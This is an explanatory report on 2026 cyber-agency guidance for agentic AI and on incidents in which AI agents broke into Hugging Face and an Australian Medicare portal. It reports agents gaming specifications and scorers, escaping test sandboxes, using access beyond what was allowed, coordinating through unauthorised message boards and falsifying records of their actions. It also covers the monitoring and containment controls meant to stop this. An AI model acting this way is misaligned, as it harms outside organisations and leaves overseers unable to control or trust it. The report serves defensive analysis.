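| Design and configuration | The organisation checks permissions only at start-up, or doesn't separate its agents properly | An attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system and gets from there to billing and refunds |
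| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | An update agent deletes firewall logs because a malicious employee asks it to |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth, accept invented results as true, then pick a malicious or misconfigured tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why the system did something | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't show which of them caused the mistake |

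The classes overlap a good deal. For example, the scheduling component had too much access, which is also a privilege risk, and hallucination appears under both structure and accountability. The classes therefore work better as a checklist for designers than as a way to count incidents.

Some of the risks have no close parallel in older software. The agencies warn that an agent choosing between tools is more likely to pick one with a persuasive description. An attacker could therefore get an agent to use a malicious tool by writing a persuasive description for it. The agencies recommend describing all tools in a standard format without persuasive language.

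### The procurement agent

The agencies' example of a privilege risk shows how several ordinary shortcuts can combine:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does.
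4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and inherits the agent's privileges.
5. The attacker sends carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do.
6. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so no alarm goes off and the organisation is slow to notice.

This is another confused deputy problem, and most of the remedies are familiar. The organisation should check the agent's authority at every request, issue credentials that expire when a job is done, and require human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. It should also split the work between agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads suppliers' emails can't also make payments to suppliers.

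Least privilege can't take away the agent's power to approve payments, because that is its job. The organisation can limit the size and number of payments, however. If the agent may approve at most *n* payments a day of at most *c* pounds each, and the organisation takes *d* days to notice a problem, then

loss ≤ c × n × d

With 20 payments a day of up to £2,000 and five days to notice, the organisation could lose up to £200,000. This limit is the same whether an attacker has taken over the agent or the agent has misunderstood which invoices are genuine. Reducing the time to notice, *d*, requires logs that show more than whether the agent had permission. The agencies recommend also recording which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

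### Ideas from AI safety research

The behaviour class is the furthest from traditional security work. It includes several kinds of conduct that AI safety researchers have long discussed:

- **Specification gaming** is the problem with the agent that turned off security updates to maximise uptime. The agencies also warn of over-optimisation, in which an agent goes to extremes because nobody has enforced clear limits.
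- **Deception** includes giving false information and hiding capabilities or intentions. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and keep quiet about it.
- **Altered conduct under evaluation** means that an agent behaves differently when it appears to be taking a test. The agencies attribute this to designers optimising agents for their performance on key tests.
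- **Emergent capabilities** are abilities that the designers neither programmed nor expected. An agent may also combine tools in an order nobody foresaw and turn a small error into a serious one.

The agencies first refer cautiously to actions that "humans would interpret as" deceptive, but in the next paragraph they say that some systems have demonstrated a capacity for "strategic deception". They cite no experiments for this, and their reading list contains security frameworks and standards but no study of deceptive models. A reader can't tell from the guidance how common such behaviour is.

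Some evidence came later, in August, when the AI Security Institute reported that during its cyber tests it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception more clearly than ever before in the real world, without specifically prompting for them. The institute had switched off some safeguards and was testing configurations that weren't commercially available, so the report is better evidence that the behaviour can occur than that a typical business will encounter it.

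In 2023, the NCSC and CISA treated safety tests as out of scope. The 2026 guidance, which they co-wrote, recommends testing for specification gaming, comparing an agent's goals with the ones its operator approved, and checking whether its stated intentions match its actions. The problems these checks look for can arise without an attacker. The agencies don't explain the change, but a likely reason is that an agent can delete logs or turn off updates, which is clearly a problem for the security team, while a chatbot's bad answer rarely is.

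The scenario for this class still involves an attacker, a malicious employee who asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't in the IT group that should give such orders. This is mainly a failure of access control. The example of the agent that disabled updates would have shown much better why behaviour needs its own class.

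Most of their remedies for unwanted behaviour are also security controls. The table applies some of them to the four kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Control | What the control may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Remove permission for the shortcut, or require approval | Shortcuts that use only permitted actions |
| Deception | Compare the agent's reports with logs it can't edit | Something the agent knows and doesn't mention |
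| Altered conduct under evaluation | Monitor the agent in real use | Rare misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet |
| Emergent capabilities | Isolate the agent and approve each tool in advance | Harmful combinations of approved tools |

Deception is the hardest of these behaviours for a security team to detect. The team can use logs to catch an agent that changes a firewall rule and denies it, but the logs may contain no suspicious action if the agent finds a vulnerability and doesn't report it.

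The agencies also suggest that developers train agents in simulated environments, where mistakes do no real harm, and use adversarial tests and reward modelling to detect specification gaming. A reward model scores an agent's behaviour, and the agencies want those scores to reflect security as well as performance. They say evaluators should vary the test conditions, for example by adding other agents or changing when a test takes place. Evaluators should also sample many responses to the same prompt, because a single run may not show everything an agent can do.

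This advice conflicts somewhat with the agencies' account of evaluation. If optimising agents for tests teaches them to adapt to tests, then training them on tests for specification gaming may teach some of them to game specifications only when they are not being tested. The agencies acknowledge that the limits of current methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible", which is a good reason to rely so heavily on controls outside the model.

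### An incident at a gym

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that someone's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The next day, ASD (2026) described the incident in a note as an example of the goal misalignment covered in the May guidance, and used the term "specification gaming". The agent had done what its user asked in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved.

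ASD's explanation comes from its comments on a news report, not from a published investigation. An investigator would need to know exactly what the user had asked for to establish that this was specification gaming. An instruction such as "Book me into the class whatever it takes" would make the user partly responsible. ASD says that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software can make such incidents more likely.

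The incident was a safety problem for the user, whose assistant went too far, but the gym would reasonably treat it as a security problem, because a stranger's software changed its records. ASD therefore gives each side different advice. It tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions, especially when other people could be affected. It tells online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale", and to scan their software and authenticate their users properly.

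The other customer couldn't follow either piece of advice, because they hadn't chosen to use an agent and didn't control the gym's software.

### The NCSC's own advice

The NCSC published its own advice on agents twice in 2026. The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a blog post of 15 May, summarises the joint guidance and adds a test. In the version reposted by New Business, an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The NCSC also asks organisations, before they connect an agent to real systems, to decide who can stop it and make sure that person has the authority and incentive to do so. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, incident plans should cover "loss of control" as well as failures and misuse.

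Few agents would pass this test if "understand" meant knowing why the model chose an action. In the same post, the NCSC says that frontier models are notoriously difficult to interpret and that agents are even harder to explain. The NCSC probably means that the operator should be able to follow what the agent is doing.

More detailed advice followed on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken actions nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, describes the advice as interim until formal guidance replaces it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links it to the AI Security Institute's tests in July.

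The NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. A person may approve each action in advance, watch and intervene when necessary, or leave the agent to work unsupervised. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that organisations should also write down the agent's "red lines" and tell it when to stop and ask. On long tasks, they may have to repeat important instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent's software may compress the earlier part of a task and lose a rule.

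The NCSC warns against relying on instructions alone, or on the safeguards built into a model. It says agents should always run in a sandbox, and ranks network restrictions in four levels, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its AI model |
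| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which contains the model too |

A hospital's procurement agent could run at level 2 at most, because it has to contact suppliers. An agent that sorts old invoices could run at level 4. A similar scale for computing ranges from agents that share a machine with other work to agents on dedicated hardware.

Heaton points out that an agent with read-only access can still leak data, for example by putting a patient's name into a web address it visits, and says an approved list of sites prevents such leaks. It prevents most of them, but data could still leak through an approved site that accepts messages or files from strangers.

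The NCSC also suggests that organisations start by running agents only during office hours, when more people are watching, and let them work at night once the controls have proved effective. It says organisations should make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace, which would help the gym find out whose assistant had changed its waiting list. To "pull the plug", organisations may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

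### The case for containment

Most of these controls depend on an argument that the agencies don't spell out. An agent can act only through its permissions and connections. Let P stand for everything they allow, S(P) for all the sequences of actions that P makes possible, and H(s) for the harm that one sequence would do. Then

worst harm = max H(s), with s drawn from S(P)

The formula doesn't include the agent's motive. If an organisation reduces P until the worst harm is tolerable, it doesn't need to know whether the agent has misread its goal, deceived its testers or obeyed a hacker. For example, the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. This would have protected the firewall logs from the malicious employee, and would also protect them from an agent trying to hide its own mistakes.

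The strongest argument for a cyber agency's approach to model behaviour is that a hospital can use the controls before anyone has solved alignment. But this argument holds only if the organisation can tightly restrict an agent's permissions, those restrictions work, and people can catch any harmful actions that remain possible.

**Tight permissions** are hard to design because harm can come from combinations of actions. An agent with ten possible actions has 100,000 possible five-step sequences, too many for anyone to review. Agents that write and run code are even harder to restrict. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, explains that an application can check a command before it starts but can't control what the resulting program does. An agent that may run tests but not delete files could write a test that deletes them. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing the limits in the operating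 system.

Organisations also often fail to set limits that are well within their power. NVIDIA's red team spent six months assessing agents, from coding tools to always-on assistants. The agents it managed to exploit typically had the same faults: no control over who could use them, tools that could run any code, no restrictions on outgoing traffic, and passwords or keys in plain text. These findings suggest that permissions are often much looser than they need to be, though the team doesn't say that most agents have these faults.

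A sandbox may not contain a capable agent. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandbox. ASD (2026) had already described how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July, partly through a previously unknown flaw, and reached Hugging Face's systems.

Multiple layers of defence reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. If three layers each had a 5% chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail on average only once in 8,000 attempts. But if the layers share software, one flaw may defeat several of them.

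The chance of an escape depends on the model's motives and behaviour, which containment was supposed to make unimportant. An agent that treats an obstacle as part of the problem to be solved may keep testing the boundary instead of stopping.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. If an agent takes 1,200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the organisation needs ten people reviewing full-time. The agencies therefore reserve human approval for high-impact actions and say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions qualify. This is sensible, but it catches only harm that somebody foresaw. For example, removing one name from a gym's waiting list probably wouldn't count as high-impact, so an agent could do it without approval.

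The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. However, agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and in the agencies' own scenario for structural risk, agents accept each other's invented results.

People have more time when they can undo an action. For example, an organisation can restore a changed setting from a backup, but it can't recall a leaked patient record.

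ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that the AI Security Institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in its tests. But researchers running an evaluation know that something may go wrong, so they are better placed to spot problems than a busy office worker approving an agent's requests.

A survey offers weaker evidence that companies lack proper oversight. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Andrew Bolster of the software security company Black Duck says 84% of teams want a person to check an agent's output before it gets near production, but only 30% have a formally governed process for AI coding tools. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't the share of companies without human review.

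Containment remains the most useful defence for an ordinary organisation such as a hospital, which can restrict an agent's access far more easily than it can change a model's behaviour. It works best for narrow tasks and for agents that can't bypass the controls. As agents become more capable and take on broader jobs, security depends more on how they behave within their permissions and whether they try to exceed them.

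ASD seems to agree that containment isn't enough. In its July note, it asked for "strong model alignment" and safety testing alongside cyber security controls. The note is for organisations considering adopting agents. Few of them train models themselves, so most can only ask the developer for evidence.

### Does AI security belong inside cyber security?

The agencies argue that AI security should stay within existing cyber security frameworks because AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT systems and benefit from the same proven principles. A single framework should also make it less likely that two teams each leave a problem to the other.

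NVIDIA's findings support them. Missing access controls and plain-text passwords are faults any security team would recognise. The NCSC also wants organisations to monitor agents much as they monitor human users, which their security teams already know how to do.

But the agencies give several arguments against their own position. When it released the guidance, ASD (2026) said that agents introduce security, governance and accountability risks that "differ" from those of traditional software. In the guidance itself, the agencies say that rules designed for people don't always work for agents, and that examining components one at a time isn't enough. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* gives one reason: an agent's behaviour may depend on probabilistic model outputs, so it isn't fully determined in advance. An engineer can test a firewall rule and expect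 the same result tomorrow, but an agent may respond differently to the same request.

The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding dangerous interactions between the parts of a system, including people. They want organisations to use it for safety and security together. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection that threat modelling overlooks the harm a system can do while working normally.

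The agencies' view of "AI security as part of cyber security" is convincing as advice about organisation. A hospital should have one inventory of its systems, one incident plan and one team that can switch off an agent at night. The view is less convincing about expertise, because experience with firewalls won't teach a security team that has never evaluated a model how to tell whether an agent behaves better in tests than in normal use. The agencies' own chapter on behaviour contradicts this view if it means that the hospital needs no new skills.

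### Low-risk tasks only?

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They open the guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities", but they don't say whether organisations should withdraw those agents.

Much of their other advice would be unnecessary if everyone followed the rule. They explain how to approve high-stakes actions and how to issue temporary credentials for privileged ones. They also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy gradually, and their conclusion tells organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks. In its July note, ASD likewise treats such tasks as a starting point, and calls agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defence. The NCSC's August advice allows for agents that work in live systems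 with little or no human intervention, if the controls match the risk.

The stricter rule would also be hard to apply, because a task's name is a poor guide to its risk. A task that sounds harmless, such as booking a gym class, can still be risky. In the procurement example, the attacker got in through a low-risk tool. The risk depends on everything the agent can reach and everyone its actions can affect.

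The NCSC has the same difficulty with its own plans for defence. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the agency has a framework for finding the least risky defensive actions to automate, which often means having AI advise a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC says more research is needed to prove that these actions are low risk. The British government is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents for cyber defence.

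The word "only" in the May guidance is therefore best read as a warning to organisations that have not yet deployed agents. The guidance offers less help to an organisation that already runs an agent in a power station. The agencies tell it to keep evaluating the agent and to reduce the agent's autonomy and access "in response to failures", but acting after a failure may be too late there.

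## A test case: AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but didn't know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

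The incident doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between security and safety that the NCSC and CISA drew in 2023. Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion, which is a security matter. But no person meant to harm the company, so if intention is the criterion, the incident was an accident and therefore a safety matter.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a known flaw in a program and must build a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with no direct internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the safeguards that its commercial products have. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a more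 restricted form, accounted for less.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of the agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

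The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also used an account at a company OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. In the following days, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

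OpenAI's technical report describes the motive as cheating and says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded more specifically that the agents seem to have broken into another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. The agents had a general way to produce the flags within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

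Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents during training and the company's own response. It could also redact information that wasn't public. The investigators were not paid, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The main counts are probably about right, since they come from the message board. The conclusion about motive depends more on how the investigators interpreted the agents' messages and written reasoning.

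### The Medicare portal and other cases

In June, an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, and it broke in after a website blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

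Like the agents in the July test, this agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. But nobody had asked it to hack anything, so a hacking test can't explain what it did.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Build attacks on software in a test | Research spending on medicines |
| Date of the intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
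| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | The Australian government on 24 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It took about a month to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It reported a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. Writing to such a mailbox is a normal way for a researcher to report a flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had exploited it.

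The government called the impact minor. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contacts with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But documents tabled later show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

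These were the best-known of many cases. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* says that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that Anthropic has disclosed two such events, and that Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment. In several cases the testing company Irregular was evaluating the agents, so the developer shared responsibility for containing them.

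### What the victim sees

For Hugging Face, this was much like any other intrusion. The agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet, exploited flaws in the company's software and spread to other systems. A summary by IMDA, a Singaporean government body, describes the events in the terms a security team would use for a human attacker. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and replaced stolen credentials without knowing the attacker's identity or goal.

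The agencies' existing advice on limiting permissions and rehearsing incident response applies here. Patching would have helped less, because some of the flaws were unknown.

Speed was one difference from an ordinary intrusion. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several. Dubach, summarising the company's timeline, counts about 17,600 actions over roughly five days. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that security leaders should be able to say whether they can spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast.

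The target was also unusual, and a threat model based on what attackers usually want could easily have missed it. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, which are of little use to a thief, but an agent with a research question still broke into it. Similarly, a hospital that publishes waiting times on an old server might reasonably decide that no criminal would bother with it, but an agent looking for that data might still break in.

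### What the developer sees

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' conduct to four patterns: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI had no outside adversary to keep out.

Training had encouraged some of this. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website didn't allow it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The Five Eyes agencies recommend simulated environments for training agents, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a faulty simulation can teach an agent habits that cause harm later.

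OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test needn't stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken over an internal service that supplied the agents with software. They repaired it, withdrew a shared password and wiped the message board without realising its significance.

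OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. The security team had closed the openings it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and the same habits from training.

OpenAI has since tested its commercial safeguards. In preliminary experiments, its usual instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents, about seven would still have taken part. Even that few would matter a good deal, because a single agent found 14 exposed logins and shared them with the rest. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and models may behave differently in other settings.

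### Were the agents "rogue"?

Critics object that calling an agent "rogue" shifts blame from the company to its software. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable told TechRadar that the label is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". The software developer Willison (2026) files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks", although that term could also suggest nobody was at fault. OpenAI's conduct supports the critics, because it missed warnings, decided to run hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and decided to resume them two days after discovering a serious break-in.

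Others think ordinary negligence doesn't describe what happened. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one. In transcripts published in August, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and arguably unauthorised, and then continued. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) statement in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". In OpenAI's example of how agents influenced each other, one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

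The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure. It also says the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published, and checking it wasn't part of their job.

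Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Both sides can be right, because negligence is a judgement about OpenAI and "rogue" is a description of the agents. But "rogue" is misleading because it suggests that the agents departed from their training, when training had rewarded similar conduct. Calling the incident negligence, meanwhile, doesn't tell a developer which precautions would have been enough. Closing a single gap would not have been enough, because OpenAI's agents found another way out within days.

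### What the cyber agencies did

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Its note described the intrusion as the result of "testing conducted by OpenAI" and stressed that the test conditions didn't reflect normal use. It repeated the familiar controls for organisations that adopt agents. It also called for model alignment but gave no advice on how a developer might achieve it.

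ASD presumably didn't know that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, since OpenAI had not yet found the intrusion. Services Australia told ASD about it on 15 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and ASD then helped with the forensic investigation. The government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The Department of Home Affairs later issued a mandatory direction to government bodies, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

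According to Mascellino, the British NCSC's interim advice of 20 August calls for organisations to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and to block network connections by default. The AI Security Institute had not restricted its agents' access to the open internet in its July tests, according to ICAEW.

CISA appears to have made no public statement on the July intrusion at the time, but it issued joint advice on test environments and rogue agents in October. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told Nextgov that a similar incident in the federal government could begin with an authorised security test (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

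### Would the agencies' advice have helped?

The agencies published some of the advice below after the incidents, so the table shows what the controls could have done, not whether OpenAI or the victims ignored the advice.

| Weak point | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandbox had an indirect route to the internet | No connections outside the sandbox (NCSC) | Would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, unless agents broke out another way |
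| OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm | A named person who can stop an agent (NCSC) | Could have ended the activity in June, if that person had understood the alarm |
| Hugging Face had flaws that it didn't know about | Limited access and fast containment (Five Eyes leaders) | Could have reduced the damage |
| The Medicare portal was an old system | Replacement or isolation of old systems (Five Eyes leaders) | Might have prevented the intrusion |
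| The Australian government didn't notice the intrusion | Logging and monitoring | Could have revealed it months earlier |

Cutting the sandbox off completely looks like the most effective of these measures. OpenAI had kept the internal software service so that agents could install programs, but removed it after the incident. Individual passwords would have helped less, because OpenAI withdrew the shared password before the attack and the agents built their second message board without it.

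Isolation wouldn't have worked for the agent in the Medicare case, because its task required internet access. Even limiting it to an approved list of websites might not have stopped it. A list for research on Australian health spending would probably include the Medicare statistics portal, which publishes such data. The operator would have had to control what the agent did on the site. A company with billions of training and test runs to supervise can't practically have people approve each step, so much of that control would have to be automatic.

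Better security also doesn't explain why the agents attacked. Researchers told Axios that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate how training and deployment led to the worst cases, preferably with independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The Five Eyes guidance recommends tests for specification gaming, but it doesn't specify how many warning signs should halt a training run or how to determine whether retraining has removed a behaviour or only hidden it.

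The agencies' advice on running agents also does little to help organisations like Services Australia, which needed someone to tell it about the intrusion quickly and make sure the message arrived. British ministers have suggested new rules on reporting AI incidents.

An agency investigating an intrusion can usually learn a lot from the victim's servers, but it would also need the developer's training records to find out why an AI agent attacked. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts with METR and Redwood Research, but it excluded the earlier incidents that occurred during training from the scope of their investigation.

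## What force the guidance has: standards, law and uptake

Most of the cyber agencies' advice on AI is voluntary, but some of it has since become part of a code of practice and a European standard, and it overlaps with binding law. OpenAI took about a month to tell Services Australia that an agent had broken into the Medicare portal. In October 2026, TechRadar reported that none of the companies whose agents had entered outside systems had yet been punished.

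| Degree of force | Example | What can happen to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The 2023 guidelines | Nothing directly |
| Code of practice | The UK's AI cyber security code, January 2025 | It can't say that it follows the code |
| Technical standard | ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | It can't claim conformity, and may lose customers who ask for it |
| Legal duty | The EU's AI Act | A regulator can investigate and fine it |

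The boundaries are less firm than they appear in the table. CISA described the 2023 guidelines as "suggestions and mitigations", but regulators might still use them. A hospital can also write a voluntary standard into a contract, and its supplier then has to follow it.

### One requirement in three documents

All three voluntary documents in the table ask developers to publish cryptographic hashes of their models. They are the 2023 guidelines, in the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023); the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025); and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body based in France.

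| | 2023 guidelines | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | "you compute and share cryptographic hashes and/or signatures of model files" | "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" |
| What it covers | Model files and datasets | Model components that the developer makes available to others |
| When | As soon as the model is trained | No time given |
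| Signatures | Included | Not mentioned |

The UK government made the requirement firmer by giving it a number, naming who must meet it and using "shall". It also narrowed the requirement by dropping the datasets, the timing and the signatures.

Losing the signatures matters because the hashes are supposed to let customers verify a component's "authenticity", but a hash only shows that a file matches a published number. An intruder who swaps the model on a download page may be able to swap the hash too, and the hospital's check would then succeed. To forge a signature, the intruder would need the developer's secret key. Developers can still sign their models, but publishing only hashes meets the requirement.

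Other requirements became more detailed. The 2023 guidelines listed the sources of training data among the things to document. Under the code, developers who use public data have to record how they obtained it, and the government recommends noting at least the web address and date. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether it was in the training data.

ETSI copied the code's sentence on hashes word for word, and one of ETSI's definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code".

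### What a standard adds

In the UK code, "shall" marks "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so it applies only to companies that choose to follow the code. ETSI's drafting rules allow "must" only in direct quotations. In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks what a company has to do before it can claim to meet the standard.

Outsiders can also check whether a company meets a standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which developed the UK code, commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The guide gives examples for chatbots, fraud detection and other systems, but doesn't cover how to verify that a company has met each provision. ETSI has a separate specification for that, TS 104 216.

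Some provisions will still be hard to assess. One requires developers and the organisations that run their systems to ensure that the systems "withstand" adversarial attacks. Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, so an assessor would have to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable.

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, a little over two years after the agencies published the 2023 guidelines. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian version took effect on 31 December 2025 (EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025)), and Slovenia has adopted the standard too (SIST's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026)). The deadline binds the standards bodies and doesn't oblige any company to use the standard.

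In its May 2026 blog post on agents, which New Business reposted, the NCSC refers readers to the ETSI standard and describes its requirements as a baseline for AI systems, including agents. The standard has no separate provisions for agents, but it requires developers to build and tune models in dedicated environments with strict separation and least privilege. ETSI's stated reason is to prevent leaks of non-public training data. The same isolation could also contain agents, which was OpenAI's problem in July, but an assessor looking only for data leaks might approve a sandbox from which an agent could reach the internet.

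The NCSC can't enforce this guidance. The agency describes itself in its slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, as the national technical authority but "not a policy department or a regulator". DSIT had promised to keep the code in line with ETSI's standard, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the department no longer exists.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has binding cybersecurity rules for two groups. The first is high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lifecycle. Where relevant, their providers must guard against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The same article also covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker, so it combines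 two kinds of problem that the NCSC and CISA separated in 2023.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

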